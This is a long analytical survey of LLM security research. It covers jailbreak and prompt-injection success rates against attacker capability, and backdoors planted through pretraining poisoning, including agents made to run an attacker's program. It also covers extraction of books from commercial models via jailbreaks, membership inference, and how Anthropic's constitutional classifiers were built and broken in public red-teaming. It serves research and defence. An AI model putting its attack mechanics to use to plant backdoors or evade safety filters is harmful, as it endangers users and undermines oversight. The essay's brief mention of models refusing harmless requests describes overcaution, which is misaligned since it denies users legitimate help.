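Even the low success rates in Pal's table give an attacker a decent chance of succeeding over repeated attempts, because they are for single attempts. An attacker who made ten independent attempts, each with a 12.6% chance of success, would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.874¹⁰ ≈ 74%. The true figure is probably lower, because attempts at the same request aren't independent, and a model may refuse some requests in any template. It would still be well above 12.6% if different templates worked on different requests.

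### The attacker's ability matters too

Size may matter mainly because larger models are usually more capable. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured capability directly, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. They removed the refusal training from 22 open models and had them try to jailbreak 29 targets in more than 600 pairings. Models with higher scores were better attackers, and success dropped quickly once the target's score exceeded the attacker's.

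Their median curve for the success rate s, given an attacker's score a and a target's score t, is

$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s} = 1.73\left(\ln\frac{a}{1-a}-\ln\frac{t}{1-t}\right)-0.79$$

If the attacking and target models both score 60%, the formula gives a success rate of 31%. Raising the target's score to 80% cuts this to 8%. But if someone releases an open model that also scores 80%, attackers can use it and the rate returns to 31%, although the target hasn't changed. According to the formula, a model becomes easier to attack as better attacking models become available.

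Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than the curve predicts. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that heavy safety training was the reason. Such training has a drawback, since Llama 2 was also known for refusing harmless requests. Later Llama models followed the general trend.

Panfilov and colleagues also forecast that human testers will become less effective as models become more capable than they are. This forecast is less certain, because people can apply what they learn from one successful jailbreak to the next, which the four attack methods in the study did not do.

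The attacker's ability also matters for prompt injection. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) had a language model write and refine text meant to hijack an agent regardless of what its user had asked for. Against an agent running Qwen3-4B, text by OpenAI's GPT-5 worked 45.2% of the time, compared with 10.7% for text by the weaker GPT-5-mini.

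Access to the weights helped attackers less than a good writer did. Gradient search, which needs the weights, reached only 24.1% against the same agent and took more computing time. When Hofer and colleagues replaced the gradient with random choices, the search worked about as well. This weakens the case for keeping weights secret as a defence against hijacking, because the better attack did not use them.

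### Moving an attack to another model

An attacker can save computation by searching for an attack on a small model and reusing it on a large one. When Ehghaghi and colleagues tried attacks found by gradient search on Qwen3-8B, the attacks succeeded on 15% of requests in HarmBench and 6% in JailbreakBench, another public test set. Further search steps on the source model soon stopped helping. It isn't clear how much computation this saved, because the paper identifies the source as an 8-billion-parameter Tulu model in one place and a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model in another.

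Hofer and colleagues attacked larger and more recent models. They ran gradient search on Qwen3-4B for 800 steps, kept tasks on which the resulting injections worked, and tested the injections on other models. Some injections were made for a single task, while others were meant to work on many.

| Target | Success, single-task | Success, reusable |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
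| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

Injections made for a model with 4 billion parameters still worked about half as often on a related model nearly sixty times its size, but almost never on the closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The target's relationship to the original model therefore seems to matter more than the target's size, probably because related models share much of their training.

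These failures don't show that GPT-5 is safe from injection. When Hofer and colleagues had a language model attack it directly, reusable injections worked 4.7% of the time. Across four separate searches, at least one attempt succeeded on 30% of the tasks, which matters because a criminal who can send many e-mails may need only one to work.

Some jailbreaks transfer much better than these injections. *SoK* (2026), a survey of robustness against jailbreaks, reports that the best attack it compared succeeded about 43% of the time on average when moved to another model. Several attacks worked better on the new model than on the original, probably because the original was harder to fool. So the argument from secrecy holds fairly well for strings found by gradient search but poorly for some other attacks.

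### Longer reasoning as a defence

A provider can also have a model reason for longer before it answers. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini without training them against the attacks. They argued that years of growth in model size had done little for robustness and that reasoning time might do more.

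More reasoning time made the model harder to fool when the rules were clear. The researchers planted commands in web pages that the model had to read, and in most settings the attack success rate fell to zero as reasoning time increased. They also asked forty human testers to jailbreak o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. The testers needed 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at the middle three and 22.6 at the highest. The defence clearly raised the number of attempts needed, but only about doubled it, and the averages come from just 20 successful prompts per level.

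Reasoning helped much less against reworded requests for harmful information. An automated attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning, often by removing the harmful purpose from the question. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to unclear rules about information that has both good and bad uses. A model can think for a long time and still reasonably decide to answer a question that looks innocent.

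*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in twelve open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Raising the limit on QwQ-32B's reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens increased the share of planted commands it ignored from about 35% to 75%. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of harmful requests at every limit.

The results reversed when Wu and colleagues examined the reasoning instead of the answer. They point out that if each token has a small chance p of containing something forbidden, the chance that it appears somewhere in L tokens is at least

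$$1-(1-p)^L$$

If an event has an independent 0.0001 chance of occurring at each token, the chance that it occurs at least once is 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. In tests of one 14-billion-parameter model, the share of cases in which its reasoning was free of planted instructions fell from about 90% to under 20%. This matters most when the attacker wants to read a secret or a dangerous explanation, and less when the attacker wants the agent to act, since the agent may mention a command in its reasoning and then ignore it.

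Providers that hide reasoning to prevent copying therefore also stop this leak, as long as nobody can extract the hidden text. But long reasoning can be unsafe even when it is hidden. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found that very long reasoning can weaken refusals, with attack success rates of at least 94% against four commercial models.

### What small open models can tell us about frontier models

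Most of the careful measurements come from models far smaller than the best commercial ones. Researchers can control how a small open model runs and attack it thousands of times at little cost, which makes small models useful for comparing attacks. Some trends also seem to carry over. The curve that Panfilov and colleagues fitted to Qwen2.5 models closely matched the success rates against closed reasoning models from Google and OpenAI. However, all of those targets were more capable than any attacker in the study, so this comparison tested the curve only where it predicts low success.

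Success rates on small models are a poor guide to success rates on larger ones. The template attack that worked on Qwen2.5-7B for 94% of requests might do much worse against a frontier model, which has had more safety training and may sit behind an output filter. Small models can also look safer than they are because they lack the skill to do what the attacker asks. Hofer and colleagues suspected that Gemma3-4B resisted injection partly because it struggled to use tools. A more capable model with the same weakness could carry out the attacker's command.

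The newest closed models in these comparisons, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also more than a year old. Developers have since changed the models and their safeguards, and attackers have better models to work with, so neither the 2% nor the 30% from the study by Hofer and colleagues is a reliable estimate for models on sale today.

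## Does size help the attacker? Poisoned and memorised training data

Size gives a model some protection against trickery, but it could either help or hinder attacks on training data. A larger model learns more from each example, which should help attackers who want it to absorb a poisoned document or repeat a private one. It also trains on more text, which should dilute the influence of any single document. Which effect is stronger depends on the attack, and especially on how often the same material appears in the data.

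### From a percentage to a number

Before late 2025, studies of poisoning during pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns to predict text, assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. If an attack does need a fixed percentage, larger models are harder to poison because they are trained on more data. A common rule, Chinchilla scaling, calls for about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. A model with 600 million parameters then needs 12 billion tokens, and an attacker would have to plant 12 million of them to control 0.1%. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the attacker would have to plant 260 million, far more than most attackers could.

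In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, to teach the model to write gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

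The attack worked with 250 documents at every model size, but not with 100. Souly and colleagues measured the change in perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably degraded, and with 250 documents the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them make up this share of a training set of D tokens:

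$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{D} = \frac{420{,}000}{D}$$

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6 billion (half the usual amount) | 0.007% | 3,600 |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

The largest training set held 43 times as much text as the smallest, yet the same 250 documents were enough to poison models trained on either. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the poison's smaller share of the data. Another likely reason is that the trigger phrase appears nowhere in the clean text, so training on more clean text doesn't teach the model to respond to it normally.

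They found the same pattern with other behaviours. In one experiment, they continued training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters so that a trigger would make it switch from English to German. Success depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, whether those examples made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. In another, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

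These results reverse the argument that size makes models harder to attack. As developers collect more text, attackers get more places to plant documents but don't need to plant more of them.

The percentage still matters to an attacker who simply wants to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how corrupted training text affects a model's predictions of clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed

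$$\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^{a}$$

where ε is the poisoned share and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. If a were 1, for example, a tenfold reduction in the poisoned share would reduce the damage tenfold. More clean data therefore does protect a model's general quality, though not against a backdoor that clean data never contradicts.

### What 250 documents have not been enough for

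A backdoor that makes a model write gibberish is easy to plant and fairly harmless. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that the result doesn't show 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data, and that the largest model tested was much smaller than frontier models. Souly and colleagues acknowledge similar limits. They didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

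Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour through a full training process. They trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. They poisoned only the pretraining data, aiming to make the agent download and run an attacker's program when it saw a trigger. The trigger was either a rare string of symbols or an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name.

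With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the backdoor survived all later training. The table gives the success rate for a single try and the rate at which at least one of 32 tries at the same prompt succeeds.

| Parameters | File path, one try | File path, 32 tries | Rare string, one try | Rare string, 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
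| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

Larger models were clearly easier to poison when the amounts of clean and poisoned text stayed the same. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so those tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

But when Hu and colleagues tried 250 documents, the attack failed in all five runs. Their documents averaged only about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contained about an eighth as much text as the 250 that Souly and colleagues used. The runs with 2,500 documents, about 500,000 tokens, are a fairer comparison. Even in those runs, the attack succeeded on at most 1.4% of prompts after 32 tries. Hijacking an agent therefore seems to take much more poison than making a model write gibberish.

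It is also unclear whether the required number of poisoned documents stays constant for this kind of backdoor. Hu and colleagues planted 50,000 documents with the rare trigger in the training data of models of all three sizes, and gave the larger models more clean text, roughly as the Chinchilla rule recommends. The success rates over 32 tries were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, from the smallest model to the largest. Each figure comes from a single run, and results varied a lot between runs, so these figures don't show a trend.

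Fine-tuning experiments support the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their percentage of the data, but the number needed varies widely. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to plant a backdoor in an agent with 4 billion parameters by poisoning its fine-tuning data. No attempt with fewer than 750 poisoned examples worked, and success became common only from about 1,000. One run with 750 failed even though they made up 49% of the data.

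In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), the attacker poisons an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on top of an existing model. Five poisoned examples never worked on a model with 1.5 billion parameters but worked 26% of the time on one with 7 billion. With 15 examples, the attack worked 96% of the time on the larger model. The number of examples a backdoor needs ranges from a handful to many thousands, depending on the behaviour and the stage of training, so 250 is not a universal threshold.

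Not every kind of poison lasts better in larger models. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted a preference for one company over its rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. After instruction training, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. This result may differ from the agent experiment's because the preference had no trigger. Later training on ordinary questions and answers can weaken a general preference but may never affect a response to a rare string.

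### Getting poison into the data, and keeping it out

An attacker also has to get the documents into a developer's training set. Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for one route, public comment sections. They worked from real web pages collected by Common Crawl, an archive that many developers use, and simulated the comments instead of posting them. They found comments on 3.4% of pages. Of the comments they inserted there, 71.9% survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters for language and quality. The chance for a page picked at random is therefore

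$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.13\%$$

To get 250 poisoned pages into the training data, an attacker would have to try about 186,000 pages, of which only about 6,300 would have comments. Graf and colleagues give a cautious range of 100,000 to 1 million pages and consider this feasible with automated posting.

This estimate counts a page with one poisoned comment as a whole poisoned document. The simulated comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, while the documents Souly and colleagues planted averaged 1,680 tokens. If the total amount of poisoned text also matters, matching their 420,000 tokens would take 8,400 surviving comments, and so about 210,000 posts. A well-organised campaign might manage that. The same calculation excluded online advertisements because their text doesn't appear in the plain text that crawlers collect.

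Developers can try to remove the poison before training. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested several such defences, including word-frequency filters and language models that judged each example, against one poisoning attack. The attack succeeded 56% of the time on average without a defence and 48% to 53% with one. Even "oracle" versions of the defences, which had information a real defender would lack, made little difference.

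Another option, proposed in *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026), is to have a language model rewrite the training text. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed gibberish and other unnatural strings but kept about two-thirds of the false claims. It may therefore work best against the kind of poison that Souly and colleagues used. Poison in ordinary prose is harder to remove and was also much more effective in the agent experiment. With the file-path trigger, the largest model's success rate over 32 tries was 92.7% when the poisoned documents described the planted behaviour as a fact, but 3.2% when they imitated conversations.

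Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions than to clean its data. The agent must eventually issue a command to cause harm, regardless of how the backdoor got in. The operator can run commands in an isolated environment or require human approval for risky ones. This protects against the harmful action without having to find 250 poisoned documents among hundreds of millions.

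### How models memorise text

A model can also memorise text that nobody planted. In the standard test, researchers take 100 tokens from the training data, give the model the first 50, and check whether it produces the other 50 exactly. Fifty tokens are about 38 words, so an exact match by chance is extremely unlikely.

In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and five co-authors used this kind of test to study how memorisation changes with size. The share of sequences that they could extract grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters:

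$$m \approx \alpha + \beta \log N$$

Here m is the extracted share, N is the number of parameters, and α and β are constants fitted to the results. Size therefore helped the attacker, as each doubling added about the same number of percentage points to the extracted share. Extraction also became easier when a text appeared more often in the training data or when the prompt included more of it.

This test works poorly on commercial chatbots, because developers train them to answer questions rather than continue a passage. Milad Nasr and colleagues got around this in 2023 by asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever, which eventually made it produce pieces of its training data. The longest exact passage from that attack was slightly over 4,000 characters, according to *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026).

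### Whole books from commercial models

Ahmed and colleagues made a much larger attempt in August and September 2025, when they tried to extract thirteen books from four commercial models through the ordinary APIs, without access to logprobs. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue the text exactly. If it did, they kept asking for more without supplying any further text from the book.

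Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied without a jailbreak. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, the researchers used an automated jailbreak that resubmits a request with random changes until one version works. The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The costs cover the requests to continue but not the search for a jailbreak, which the researchers describe as cheap.

| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost |
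|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | none | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Ahmed and colleagues counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost word for word and in the right order. They also tried a novel published after the models were trained, and as expected, no model could continue it.

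Most experiments on other books recovered no more than 10% of the text, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced nearly all of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. A low percentage can still be a lot of text (4.0% of the Harry Potter book is about 3,200 words), and it can understate what a model has memorised. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but the researchers recovered more when they started again at each chapter and retried after refusals.

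The table shows that keeping a model's weights secret and restricting its answers did not prevent large-scale extraction of training data. In December 2025, three months after Ahmed and colleagues warned the companies, the extraction method still worked on some of the systems. The table doesn't show which model memorises most, because the researchers used different settings for each one and mostly reported their best run. It also can't show whether larger models leaked more, because the companies don't publish the models' sizes.

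These results don't establish whether private data is at risk. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that earlier research had found to be highly memorised by Llama 3.1 70B, an open model. Famous books probably appear in training data many times, as full copies and quotations. A private letter that appears once is much less likely to be memorised, and an attacker may not know how it begins. Someone who only wants to read a famous book also has easier ways to get it. The findings matter most for copyright disputes, where courts want to know whether a model can reproduce a protected work.

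### Detecting whether a text was in the training data

Sceptics have a stronger case on membership inference than on extraction, even though membership inference has a more modest aim. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested existing attacks on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and found that most barely did better than guessing.

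Researchers usually measure these attacks by AUC, the probability that the attack gives a higher score to a randomly chosen text from the training data than to one from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. Some earlier papers reported AUCs of about 0.8, but their outside texts were newer than the training data, which is the flaw Rando and colleagues described. Duan and colleagues attribute apparent successes to this flaw.

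Their results left open whether a stronger attack would do better. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tried one of the strongest known, the Likelihood Ratio Attack. The attacker trains many reference models that resemble the target, each on a random half of a large pool of texts. About half of the reference models have therefore seen any given text x, and the rest haven't. The attacker records how badly each model predicts x (its loss) and then compares the target's own loss ℓ with the two groups:

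$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p(\ell \mid x \text{ in the training data})}{p(\ell \mid x \text{ not in the training data})}$$

A ratio well above 1 suggests that the target trained on the text. The ratio corrects for an error in simpler attacks, which can misclassify text as training data because it is easy to predict.

Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models and used 128 reference models for each attack. The target models in the main experiment were trained once on each text, with the amount of text set by the Chinchilla rule.

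| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

The attack beat guessing at every size but never reached 0.7. Size had no consistent effect when the training data grew with the model, but larger models leaked more when Hayes and colleagues trained every model on the same 8.3 million texts. This fits the findings on memorisation and suggests that the growth in training data roughly cancels the effect of a larger model.

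A real attacker would probably do worse. The attack requires the target's loss on each text, which many APIs hide, and reference models similar to the target. If training one large model costs several million dollars, training 128 of them would cost hundreds of millions. Hayes and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper limit on what weaker, more practical attacks could achieve. But their largest model had only about a billion parameters, so the limit might differ for frontier models.

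Detecting a text is also very different from extracting it. Of the 1,000 texts that the attack most strongly identified as training data for the model with 140 million parameters, 713 really were. Guessing would have found about 500. But none of these 713 was practical to extract. Even for the easiest, the model had only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the next 50 tokens correctly. If each try succeeds with probability q, the number of tries needed for a 90% chance of at least one success is

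$$n = \frac{\ln(1-0.9)}{\ln(1-q)}$$

which is about 230,000 for q = 0.00001.

### Why one reading leaves little trace

Training adjusts a model's weights slightly after each batch of texts. A text that appears once contributes to only one adjustment, along with the rest of its batch, and many thousands of later adjustments can overwrite its effect. In experiments by Hayes and colleagues, texts from late in training were easier to detect than those from early on.

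Models also lack the space to store their whole training set word for word, even with good compression. At 16 bits per parameter and 20 training tokens per parameter, a model has 16/20 = 0.8 bits of storage for each token. It has to learn patterns that many texts share, which makes a typical news report easy to predict whether or not the model has seen it. Duan and colleagues describe the resulting boundary between texts inside and outside the training data as inherently fuzzy.

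The attack works better when a model is trained on the same texts more than once. Hayes and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter model once on a full set of texts, and the attack's AUC was 0.620. When they trained it twice on half of the texts, keeping the total amount of training the same, the AUC rose to 0.744. For a 140-million-parameter model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

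This helps explain how 250 documents can plant a backdoor when a single document leaves hardly any trace. The 250 documents all contain the same link between a trigger and a response, so training repeats that link 250 times. Training similarly repeats the text of a famous book when the data includes many copies of it.

An investigator can also combine weak evidence from many texts. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, argue that membership inference works on large language models when it tests many documents together. Suppose an attack's scores are independent and follow a bell curve, and its AUC on single documents is only 0.55. Averaging the scores of 100 documents makes the difference between texts the model was trained on and texts it wasn't ten times as large relative to the noise, which raises the AUC to about 0.90. A newspaper could use this to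 check whether a developer trained on its archive, but it wouldn't help someone checking for a single medical record.

That record is probably at greater risk if a hospital fine-tunes a model on a small set of patient files. Fine-tuning often involves several passes over the data, and far less training follows that could overwrite what the model has learned.

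## How well do output filters hold up in tests?

If Yao and colleagues were right that censoring outputs hinders attackers, the effect should be clearest with jailbreaks, because the filter can inspect the answer the attacker needs.

### How a filter scores an unfinished answer

A modern filter is usually a language model, often smaller than the model it monitors. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built one to guard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developers first write a "constitution", a list of rules in plain English about what is allowed. The rules allow explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training then writes example questions and answers for each category in the constitution. Software translates and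 rephrases these examples, and rewrites some in the form of known jailbreaks. The developers train the filter on all of these examples and a pool of harmless text. To cover a new threat, they can edit the rules and generate new examples.

The 2025 system has two parts. An input classifier reads the user's request, and an output classifier reads the answer while the model is still writing it. After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will turn out to be harmful. Call this estimate sₜ after token t. The service stops the answer as soon as the estimate passes a threshold τ, so an answer of T tokens reaches the user in full only if

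$$\max_{1 \le t \le T} s_t \le \tau$$

Scoring every token lets the service show text to the user immediately instead of holding back the whole answer to check it. But a single wrongly scored token can cut off a harmless answer, and this is more likely in longer answers because they have more tokens to score.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe Anthropic's next version, which deals with this by averaging the scores of neighbouring tokens. It also replaces the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that reads the question and answer together, because an answer can look innocent alone but mean something else when read with the question.

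Of their components, a probe uses the least compute. It takes the numbers that the guarded model computes internally as it writes, multiplies each by a learned weight, and adds up the results. For a model with 46 layers and a width of 4,096, that takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Training a probe to judge unfinished text is slightly tricky, because the training label describes the whole exchange. Suppose half the answers with a certain opening end up harmful. Ordinary training would push the score for that opening towards 50%, although nothing harmful has appeared yet. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the error at each token by

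$$w_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where zₜ is the probe's averaged raw score at token t. This is the same softmax that turns a language model's logits into probabilities. Tokens with low scores get almost no weight, so the probe can leave the opening alone and raise its score only when the harmful part arrives. A confident false alarm gets a lot of weight, which teaches the probe to avoid it.

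### A million requests a day

The provider has to choose the filter's threshold. Lowering it catches more harmful answers but also blocks more harmless ones. In an invented example, a service receives a million requests a day, 100 of them for help with a weapon.

| Threshold | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
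| Low | 99 | 1 | 10,000 (1%) | 1% |
| Medium | 95 | 5 | 1,000 (0.1%) | 9% |
| High | 80 | 20 | 100 (0.01%) | 44% |

At the medium threshold, the filter allows 99.9% of harmless requests, but more than nine in ten of the requests it blocks are still harmless, because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by about ten thousand to one. A provider with these numbers can't treat a block as evidence of bad intent, so closing an account over one block would be foolish.

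False alarms also vary by topic. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more noticeably for chemistry questions, so a chemistry teacher could be wrongly refused far more often than average.

They set the thresholds of their second version by trying many combinations for the two classifiers and keeping the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. The filter could add at most half a percentage point of refusals on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats. The limit was 5% for single questions from WildChat and for a test set of harmless questions.

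Providers can learn more from repeated blocks on one account than from a single block. Suppose an honest customer sends 100 requests, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm. The chance of three or more blocks is about 0.015%. An attacker whose attempts are blocked 95% of the time has a 99% chance of collecting three blocks within four tries. The provider can investigate such accounts and retrain the filter on any working jailbreak it finds. The independence assumption is optimistic, because a chemistry teacher who triggers one false alarm is likely to ask about chemistry again, so someone still has to review the conversations. Attackers can also spread their attempts over many accounts, as the companies accused of copying Claude reportedly did.

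### Anthropic's first filter

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype on Claude 3.5 Sonnet by asking people to try to break it. They gave participants ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined as one method that gets detailed answers to all ten. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

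Nobody succeeded, even though an answer needed only half the detail that an unguarded model would give. When the researchers required full detail, the best participant got answers to six questions across all their attempts. The researchers suspect that even these results overstate the attackers' success, because many participants had learned to satisfy the automated grader rather than to get useful information.

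The prototype would also have refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's own chat service. A filter that refuses this much can be very robust, but it is impractical for a commercial product.

The second version was much more practical. It guarded the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives results for 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts.

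| Measure | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts that succeeded | 86% | 4.4% |
| Added refusals on real traffic | – | 0.38 percentage points |
| Added computing cost | – | 23.7% |

The figure for refusals comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to about 19 extra refusals and isn't statistically significant. If the figure is accurate, a million conversations would include 3,800 extra refusals. Covering more subjects seems to cause more false alarms. With rules for all four kinds of weapon, the improved method had a false alarm rate of about 1.74%.

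In February 2025, Anthropic put a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet online for a week and invited anyone to try to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats with it and spent about 3,700 hours. For five days, nobody got it to answer all eight. Four people did in the last two days, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

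Determined people took less than a week to get past a filter that stopped more than 95% of prepared prompts. But attacking the filter was easier in the demonstration than it would be in practice. Participants could submit an answer to an automated grader and learn at once whether it was good enough, while someone making a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filter unchanged throughout, whereas a provider would normally respond to the attacks it saw.

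### Is a universal jailbreak the right thing to count?

The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal. He thought a partial jailbreak that worked on some of the questions would still reveal concerning gaps.

Sharma and colleagues chose the goal because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs correct help with most of them. They illustrate this with a simplified model based on their most successful participant, who got full answers to 60% of the questions. If every step succeeds independently at that rate, the chance of getting full answers for all N steps is

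$$0.6^N$$

which is 0.6% for ten steps. Partial answers would raise an attacker's chances, and the researchers' own model allows for them, but they still find a reduction of several orders of magnitude for long processes.

They present the calculation only as an illustration, which seems right. A person who gets six steps from one model could look for the other four in a textbook or ask a different model. The objection is also much stronger for harms that need only one good answer. Counting universal jailbreaks makes sense when the attacker is a novice with a long project, but it can badly understate what an expert who is missing only one step could gain.

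The same experiments roughly indicate how much each part of the system contributed. On a random tenth of the prompts from the prototype test, attacks succeeded 14% of the time against a model with refusal training alone. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the input classifier, but Sharma and colleagues give no figure for the output classifier alone, which might have caught many of the same attempts.

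Among filters of five sizes trained on the same data, larger ones consistently caught more jailbreaks at the same rate of false alarms. A provider can therefore protect an old model better by giving it a larger filter, although that filter costs more to run.

### A cheaper successor

Cunningham and colleagues wanted to cut that cost. Their final system runs a probe on every conversation and sends only suspicious ones to a full classifier, which Anthropic trained from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. A false alarm by the probe uses some extra computing but doesn't block anyone. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so averaging their scores works better than averaging the scores of two ordinary classifiers.

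The tests compared four systems. In the table, a serious break is a jailbreak that got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Guarded model | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Real traffic refused | Attempts | Serious breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
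| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Probe, then classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

The final system adds less than 1% to the cost of running a model, down from about 24% for the previous generation. In December 2025, Anthropic tested it on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic on to the classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all requests.

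Cunningham and colleagues compare that 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. But in their own table, the previous generation refused only 0.073% once they had set its threshold in the same way, so the improvement seems smaller. Most of the fall probably came from the threshold and other adjustments rather than the new design.

The gain in robustness is also less certain than it looks. Participants spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious break, which took 30 hours. None found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. But one break is very little data. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 breaks on average, with a 12% chance of one or none if breaks occur independently. The guarded models also differed, and the prizes and questions changed partway through.

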